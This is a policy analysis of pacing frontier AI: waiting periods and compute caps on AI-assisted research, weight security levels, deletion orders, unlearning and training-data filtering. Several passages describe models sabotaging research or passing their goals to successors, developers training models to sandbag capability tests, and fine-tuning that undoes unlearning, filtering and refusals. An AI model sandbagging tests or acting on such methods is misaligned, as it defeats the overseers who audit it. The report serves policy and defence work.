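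California could turn its existing rule into a capability-based limit with a short amendment. Large developers already have to review their assessments before using a model extensively. The amendment would define "extensively" and forbid such use if an independent tester found that the model could, for example, break into well-defended networks. It would need an exception for the tests, with strict rules on containment, and probably another for a few staff working on safeguards.

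## Can limits on using models for AI research slow the training of new ones?

If AI models do much of the work of building new ones, a rule against using a model for that work also slows the training of the next one. A capability-based rule of this kind would apply to an existing model, so it could affect training without anyone having to forecast what the next model will be able to do. The effect would be indirect, because researchers could still train a more capable model with older tools or by hand.

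Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei describes it as a spectrum in a passage from his November essay, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). At one end, models write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

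### How much do models speed up research?

How much such a rule would slow training depends on how much help researchers would lose. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied test results for released and unreleased models, records of staffing and training compute, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

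These figures are very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the doubling is real, models must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Better algorithms in turn require both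 researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute),

so tripling the speed with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the increase in effective labour at four to nine times, or perhaps ten once she allows for good ideas becoming harder to find.

Anthropic's staff say their internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

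### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development, has made the most detailed proposals for limiting this kind of research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers the government four options.

The simplest is a temporary halt. Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training.

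A longer-lasting version would set minimum shares of a company's compute for certain uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The minimum safety share would start at about 5% while auditors worked out the details. The government would measure the capabilities of companies' best models, including internal ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

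Another approach is to let researchers use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. If a model were capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its own goals, this rule would delay its chance to do so. The public would also probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, whereas today the researchers get it first. The rule would slow fast progress more than slow progress, so the AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt that AI will soon transform research might accept it.

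The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. Even at that limit, if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. In August the AI Futures Project considered such a ceiling the best regime if officials could run it well. By December Lifland, one of its researchers, preferred caps on research compute to Amodei's proposal to let governments block training at capability thresholds.

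### Waiting periods

Amodei wants the law to require a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone can use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Its commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

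*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how an auditor could check that a developer waits before deploying a model internally. The developer sends the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For a fixed period afterward, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Training can continue during this period, because stopping it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

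The wait would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so several small improvements could together trigger a new one.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by AI Futures Project members posting as elifland and romeo, also discusses a "freeze", under which nobody could use models above a chosen capability level for AI research. It compares waits and freezes with a cap on the share of compute that a company spends on capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes setting such a cap at 15%.

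| Rule | What officials check | Role of measured capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month rule | Date training finished | None |
| Minimum compute shares | Use of compute | Helps officials adjust the shares |
| 15% cap on capability research | Use of compute | None |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Date training finished | Decides which models must wait |
| annawang's wait | Date of filing | Decides which models must wait |
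| Freeze | Test results | Sets the limit |
| Risk ceiling | Assessors' estimates | One factor in the estimate |

Only the freeze is fully a capability-based limit, so it depends on reliable capability tests. The nine-month rule doesn't need such tests, but someone has to decide when a model has finished training. If a developer updates a model every month and each update restarts the clock, the latest version never becomes old enough to use for AI research, and researchers would have to keep an unchanged older copy.

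### Why a short wait causes a short delay

During a wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. If that model makes them work at speed s₀ and the new one would make them work at speed s₁, a wait of w months delays the next model by

w × (1 − s₀/s₁),

as long as the wait ends before they finish the next model. A two-month wait costs a month if the new model would double their speed, but only half a month if it would raise it by a third.

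Suppose each new model takes 12 months of work without AI. Model A doubles the researchers' speed, B triples it, C quadruples it and D multiplies it by six. A has just finished training, and until now nobody has used AI for research. The table shows how many months later the developer would finish each of the next four models.

| Rule | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
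| Two-month wait | 7 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
| Nine-month wait | 10.5 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 25.5 |

Four two-month waits delay E by a total of less than three months. The nine-month wait delays it by ten and a half months, because the researchers have to use B to build E even though C and D already exist.

Forecasters have made more detailed estimates with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. Lifland assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model, an assumption he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive. Larsen and Dean made a rough estimate for their cap, also assuming that it began in January 2027.

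| Rule | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
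| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capability research | Rapid, self-reinforcing progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not gain that much. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would gain even less time. Lifland estimates that it would gain two to three days, because other research continues.

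The estimates are not independent, and the underlying model is sensitive to its assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a modified version of the model that treats one research skill separately: judging whether a good test result will lead to something useful in practice. Success at this is hard to measure, so AI may learn it more slowly than other research skills. The modified model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by June 2027 if AI improves at this skill as fast as at the others, and by February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast. This 20-month difference is larger than any delay in the table.

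If politics allowed, elifland and romeo would combine a cap on compute with a wait, because the cap takes effect immediately and the wait matters more later, when each new model speeds up research more. They rate caps as equal to waits or slightly better, but think the choice is close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible.

### Which work counts as AI research?

All these rules except the complete halt require someone to distinguish AI research from a company's other work. The same engineer may ask a model to repair both the billing system and the training software. Safety research is even harder to classify, because a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes the model more useful.

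Larsen and Dean would count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. The think tank IFP would instead identify the kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded a threshold for one of these kinds, incentives would shift its resources towards new products or towards making automated research safer.

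The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety share to build better models would then fund all the work itself and have to give the results to its competitors. But if researchers must publish everything, they may avoid testing the company's real models and code, which would make their work less relevant. Auditors could therefore let them withhold some details, such as a model's design.

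A safety share need not slow training. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes the extra computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from capability research, so new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the simulated policy lowers it to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured well. The policy also conflicts with a 70% minimum for customers, since it takes computing power from their share.

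### Gaming the shares

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but they seem fairly easy to game. For example, a developer could sell model access to an outside company, which would use it to produce training data and sell that data back. The developer's records would show only service to a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customer usage records. It also warns that a company could stockpile training data before a halt.

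A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If its total compute grew by 180% a year, the rate ronbodkin assumes, a 15% share would be as much compute as today's 64% after about 17 months. Better algorithms would also let researchers do more with the same compute. This is why the AI Futures Project wants officials to adjust the shares as capabilities grow. But a company could train its models to do badly on the tests officials use to decide these adjustments. To check for this, auditors could fine-tune a model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and have AI systems search the company's records for signs of such training.

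Checking any of these rules requires detailed records. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what data. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it. The summary would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not capability research, so that outsiders could judge whether it had classified them honestly. The same logs could show whether a model had started research jobs during its waiting period.

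In the supplements to their plan, Larsen and Dean say that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method by misclassifying research or running it on outside computers. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. Auditors would also need a legal right to report what they find. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence.

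### Competitors and other countries

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is a fraction of the wait Amodei recommends for all developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei has said Anthropic's wait may get longer. A law would apply the same rule to every American developer, but it would need to cover customers as well as the developer's own staff. Otherwise, a developer could release a model during its wait, and a rival could immediately use it for research.

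An American law would not apply to Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As models take over more of the research, that computing power also lets the United States run more AI researchers. Parrack notes that this advantage could shrink if China pools its chips or American export controls fail.

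A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up only part of a lead that size. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, which no lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

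## How well can an unreleased model be protected from theft?

Waiting periods, compute caps and bans on release all apply to the developer. Somebody who steals a model's weights is outside all of them.

A ban on release leaves the weights on the developer's computers, and a thief who copies them once can run the model without filters or inspections. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards and distribute unrestricted copies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) noted that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The most valuable weights may belong to an unreleased model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had one more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

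A model can be copied quickly. Harrier, the model whose developer never meant to sell it, has 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 200 gigabytes, which a thief could transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. The risk of theft also grows with time. If spies make 20 independent attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, there is a 33% chance that at least one succeeds that year.

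### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and for each group it defined a security level (SL) that should stop them.

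| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use |
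| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated network, strict limits on suppliers |

The higher levels also need independent layers of defence, in case some fail. SL3 needs two, SL4 needs four and SL5 needs eight. But strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. RAND grouped the 38 attack methods into nine categories. If a company independently has a 99% chance of blocking each category, an attacker who tries all nine still has a 9% chance of getting through.

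Limiting outgoing data would slow the theft of a model's weights, but it could also hinder legitimate work. If Harrier's developer let only 10 kilobytes a second leave the protected computers, copying the weights out would take about 231 days. At four bytes per token, the same limit allows 2,500 tokens of text a second, enough for a few hundred people to read the model's answers. But 3,000 employees who each used 50 million tokens a day would need about 1.7 million tokens a second. Their agents would have to work inside the protected network, or most of that work would stop. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

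In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Some of the work needed to reach it could take years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Security in 2026

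*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers do not say publicly which security level they have reached. Their safety frameworks give some indication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop. The list includes criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use untargeted methods. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The resulting standard is close to RAND's SL3, but without protection against the most skilled insiders.

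Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate the work of top research teams or greatly help experts make new biological weapons. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the change weakens the company's future security commitments. They also note that the new policy no longer mentions hacking, so hacking ability alone would not call for stronger security for a model like Heron.

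Anthropic's plans suggest that its security still needs much work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security that would normally accompany these networks.

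Outsiders have shown that a leading developer's defences can fail. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. Code is a different target from model weights, but access to a company's internal systems can be a step towards reaching the weights.

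AI may also be making attackers stronger. The news site CyberScoop reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. If so, a criminal group might now attempt attacks that RAND expected only from states, and SL3 measures would protect a company less than the label suggests.

### What the highest level would take

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

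Under the draft, a developer would train and run its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that is cut off from the internet. Only approved code could run there. Each enclave would have to be in a single facility, and staff would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Developers that spread a training run over several sites might have to change how they do this or stop.

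Buildings and chips take the longest. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies must approach chip designers early, because new security features take years to develop. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection that SL5 would require the AI chip itself to provide. Private companies may also need the government's help to vet staff. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

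### A training run that waited

Security concerns held back the start of training when Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company then had. He says no incident prompted the delay, and according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

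The company acted on what it expected of a model that did not yet exist, so the delay shows that a security requirement can take effect before training. It is weaker evidence that a company would keep to such a requirement if it meant a long delay, because six weeks is enough to fix known weaknesses but not to build an SL5 facility. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a pretence.

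### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without obtaining the weights, by distilling it from the model's answers, as Wren's developer did with Kestrel. RAND counts distillation among the 38 attacks, although its experts were very unsure how well it would work against leading models.

Distillation is mainly a risk after release, because it needs a steady supply of the model's answers, which a rival normally gets as a customer. A developer that sells access can limit each account's use and look for suspicious patterns, but a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts. Harrier's developer has no customers, so a rival would have to steal records of its staff's work with the model. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want companies to protect a model's outputs as well as its weights.

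A ban on release removes most of the risk of distillation but not the risk of theft, and it may even make theft more attractive. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks American companies have made distillation harder for Chinese developers, which strengthens the case for protecting the weights.

Rivals can also steal ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a company cannot secure its methods like a single file, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone could reveal an important method in a short conversation. But a rival that steals a training method still needs the chips to train a model with it, so limits on training compute would still apply. By contrast, a thief who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

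### Security before the weights exist

Suppose a law requires SL4 for any model that can break into well-defended networks. The law formally governs how weights are stored, and it applies once a model has that ability. The weights need protection from that moment, and nobody can build SL4 in the few days it takes to test a checkpoint, so it would have to be in place beforehand. In the 16 days before Osprey's developer learned of the model's new ability, a spy could have copied the weights.

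A developer can therefore be sure of complying only if SL4 is ready before training gets close to the ability. Otherwise the developer has to wait, use less compute or train a different kind of model. So a capability-based rule does restrain training, but only if somebody predicts that the model will need SL4.

Forecasting errors would do less harm than under a ban. If the forecast is too high, the developer pays for security it did not need and loses time, but can still train the model. If the forecast is too low, a dangerous model is poorly protected, though it might not be stolen.

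The forecast has to reach much further ahead, however. If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index keep rising at the recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer that needs three years to build a secure site must plan now for models 42 points above today's best. RAND suggests applying strong security by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed, which would reduce the reliance on prediction. This fits Heim and Koessler's idea of precautions that start at a compute threshold and end if capability tests show they are unnecessary.

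The dates are a bigger problem for SL5:

| Expected date | Event | Whose estimate or target |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as early 2027 | AI could automate the work of large research teams | Anthropic |
| July 2027 | Most of Anthropic's planned security improvements are finished | Anthropic |
| By 2028 | OpenAI has automated researchers | OpenAI, cited by Thiergart and colleagues |
| 2028 or 2029 | Developers can choose to adopt SL5 | SL5 Task Force |

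If these dates are right, a law requiring SL5 before anyone trains a model that could automate AI research could stop such training for a year or two. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but a developer would have a strong reason to forecast that its next model will fall just short of that capability. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy had a similar fault, because the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold if that would trigger very expensive measures.

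SL4 would be a less drastic requirement, and an international agreement could reduce the need for it. Anthropic argues that developers and states under a credible shared safety regime would not have to guard their weights against one another. Security would then only have to stop attackers outside the agreement.

### Who checks?

Inspectors can examine security before training, unlike a model's abilities, so this part of the rule needs no forecast. They could visit the data centre, confirm that the limit on outgoing data works, and hire hackers to try to steal a file of random numbers as large as the planned weights. If the hackers succeeded, the training run would not start.

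At present, developers mostly judge their own security. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the company at 10% on whether each of its risk thresholds had a matching, measurable security threshold. Some secrecy is justified because a full description of a company's defences would help attackers, but a government inspector could see the details without publishing them.

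Even a good inspection would show only that one team of hackers had failed. Anthropic's (2026) proposals for a federal law would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but a developer can report only a theft it has noticed. RAND found that most intrusions by the more advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years.

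## Can a dangerous model be destroyed, altered or recalled?

If inspectors find a forbidden model before it is stolen, the government can order its developer to delete the weights or change them until the model loses the forbidden ability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has already made a company delete models, but it did so because of the data used to train them rather than what they could do.

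### A deletion order

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever that could sort pictures by the faces in them. It told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. The FTC (2021) alleged that Everalbum had switched it on for everyone outside three American states and the European Union. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* adds that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts and used customers' pictures four times to develop face recognition technology.

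Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with those users' biometric information. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. In earlier cases Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both had kept their algorithms.

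The phrase "in whole or in part" would matter even more in an order against a dangerous AI model. Heron, for example, gained its forbidden ability only during the three weeks of reinforcement learning after pre-training. If a government ordered the developer to destroy only the finished model, the developer could keep the last pre-training checkpoint, which was legal, and repeat those three weeks. The order would have to cover earlier checkpoints, adapted versions and any smaller model trained on Heron's answers.

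### Who checks that the file is gone?

The FTC relied mostly on Everalbum's word. The company had to send a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the models no longer existed. It also had to keep compliance records, answer written requests within ten days and let officials interview any employee who agreed. FTC staff could pose as customers or suppliers without warning, and the order lasts 20 years. The order doesn't require a technical search of the company's computers.

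The order also let Everalbum keep a model if another law required it to, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as the company told the FTC. Under the same exception, the developer of a dangerous AI model would keep the weights until the lawsuit ended.

Inspectors who search for copies of a model and find none have not proved that none exist. Harrier's 200 gigabytes of weights would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Even an honest company may miss a copy. Suppose copies of a model sit in 20 places, including backups and test machines, and a clean-up has an independent 95% chance of erasing each one. The chance of erasing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% for each copy, it is still only about 82%.

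*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a cryptographic scheme for a related problem, in which people ask a company to remove their data from a trained model. The company produces a mathematical proof of what it trained on whenever it adds data, and another when it removes someone's record. A single proof is not enough, because the company could put the data back later. The scheme could help show that a declared model was changed as ordered, but it cannot rule out an undeclared copy on another disk.

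Detecting a model in use looks more promising than searching for stored copies, since a copy does nothing until somebody runs it on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that occasionally record the piece of the weights in their memory and sign the record. It rates this as moderately feasible, within one to five years. Inspectors could then check the records for a banned model. They would need the full weights, because if the chips stored only a hash, changing a single weight would defeat the check. They could also rerun parts of a model's declared training to confirm that it produces those weights, which would make it harder to pass off a banned model as a new one. But the method covers only chips that keep these records, and a thief or a dishonest developer needs few chips to run a model.

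A company that secretly keeps a model also risks being reported by its staff, who have to use the copy for it to be worth much. If 30 people know about the copy and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them does. If only three people know, the chance is 14%. Deletion orders are therefore more credible against a company that wants to use a model than against a few people who only want to keep the file.

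### The recipe survives

Deleting the weights leaves the developer with its code, data and experienced staff. Osprey's training run cost $900 million. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to repeat a result falls tenfold a year. At that rate, and at the same chip prices, a developer could repeat Osprey's result two years later for about $9 million.

The FTC objected to how Everalbum had obtained its data, so the company could still build new face recognition models from the photos of people who agreed. If a government objects to the ability itself, it also has to forbid the developer to build another model with that ability. Such an order restrains training directly, and it needs little forecasting because the training method has already produced one such model. An inspector could compare a planned training run with the old one and refuse it if the two closely match. If a developer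 used a substantially different method, someone would again have to forecast what the run would produce.

### Removing an ability

Destroying a $900 million model is wasteful if its developer can remove the dangerous abilities instead. The Sanders and Casar bill would have a federal agency supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Researchers call the removal of knowledge from a trained model unlearning. *K-Bench* (2026) divides the methods into those that change the weights and those that interfere with the model while it runs. A common way to change the weights is to train the model on two sets of text at once, minimising

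L(retain) − λ × L(forget).

L is the model's loss on each set. The "retain" set covers knowledge the model should keep, and the "forget" set covers knowledge it should lose. λ sets how much weight training gives to forgetting. If it is too large, the model gets worse at everything.

Methods that act while the model runs, such as garbling certain inputs or altering the model's internal activity, do less damage to its other abilities but may leave the knowledge in place. They do little to enforce a limit on possession, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without these methods.

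Changing the weights also often fails to remove the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) simulated an attacker who has some of the facts a model was supposed to unlearn. They fine-tuned the model on those facts, then tested it on other unlearned facts that could not be guessed from them. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy. The fine-tuning text did not contain those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

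A model can regain dangerous knowledge by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The protection quickly wore off when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A business that adapted such a model to its own work might undo the safeguard without meaning to.

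These experiments concern factual knowledge, which testers can measure with questions. Hacking ability would probably be harder to remove, because the developer wants the model to stay good at programming. If the alteration only suppresses an ability, the model might remain illegal under a law that covers systems people can "easily" modify. The developer could also keep an unaltered copy, so the regulator would again have to establish that a file no longer exists.

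Alteration works best when the developer keeps the weights and sells access online, because customers then cannot fine-tune the model freely.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% of the pre-training documents passed. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, while a gentler version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless ones from the later part of the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

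The researchers tested the models on a public set of biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on this test, when guessing should give 25%. To correct for this, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in other subjects did not fall.

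The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. But the models were small. At six operations per parameter per token, their training on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the European threshold.

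Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed individual words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The fraction was about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents instead. With both methods, the equivalent reduction in compute was greater for larger models.

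A determined attacker can still reverse the filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for somebody who already had suitable text. Their own experiments used models that learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. Leaving viral proteins out of the pre-training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. For the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning took roughly 0.4% of the compute used in pre-training. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger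 ones.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology questions and text used in their attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Protein sequences are mostly public already, but Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data on a particular family of viruses to predict its proteins well, which suggests controls on the most dangerous data could help.

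An attacker can also supply the missing information to a filtered model in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no safeguard they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They see the models' ability to use supplied text as an advantage for developers who keep their weights private, because these developers could give trusted users a database of the withheld material and everyone else only the filtered model.

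Filtering the training data serves a capability-based limit by changing the training itself. An inspector can examine the data before the run starts, which is easier than forecasting how the finished model will score. But filtering works only if somebody knows in advance which knowledge is dangerous and the ability depends on text that a filter can separate from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise scientific facts but not general tendencies, such as using toxic language. Hacking may be a poor candidate because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming, so the earlier example of a developer that filtered out hacking material may be optimistic.

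### Weights that anyone can download

A recall order for published weights could stop the developer and law-abiding websites from distributing more copies, but it could not retrieve the existing ones. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 1,000 people would still have it, and any of them could put it online again.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In one exercise, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Built-in refusals barely hindered the testers.

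GLM-5.3 is more capable than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Software companies sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

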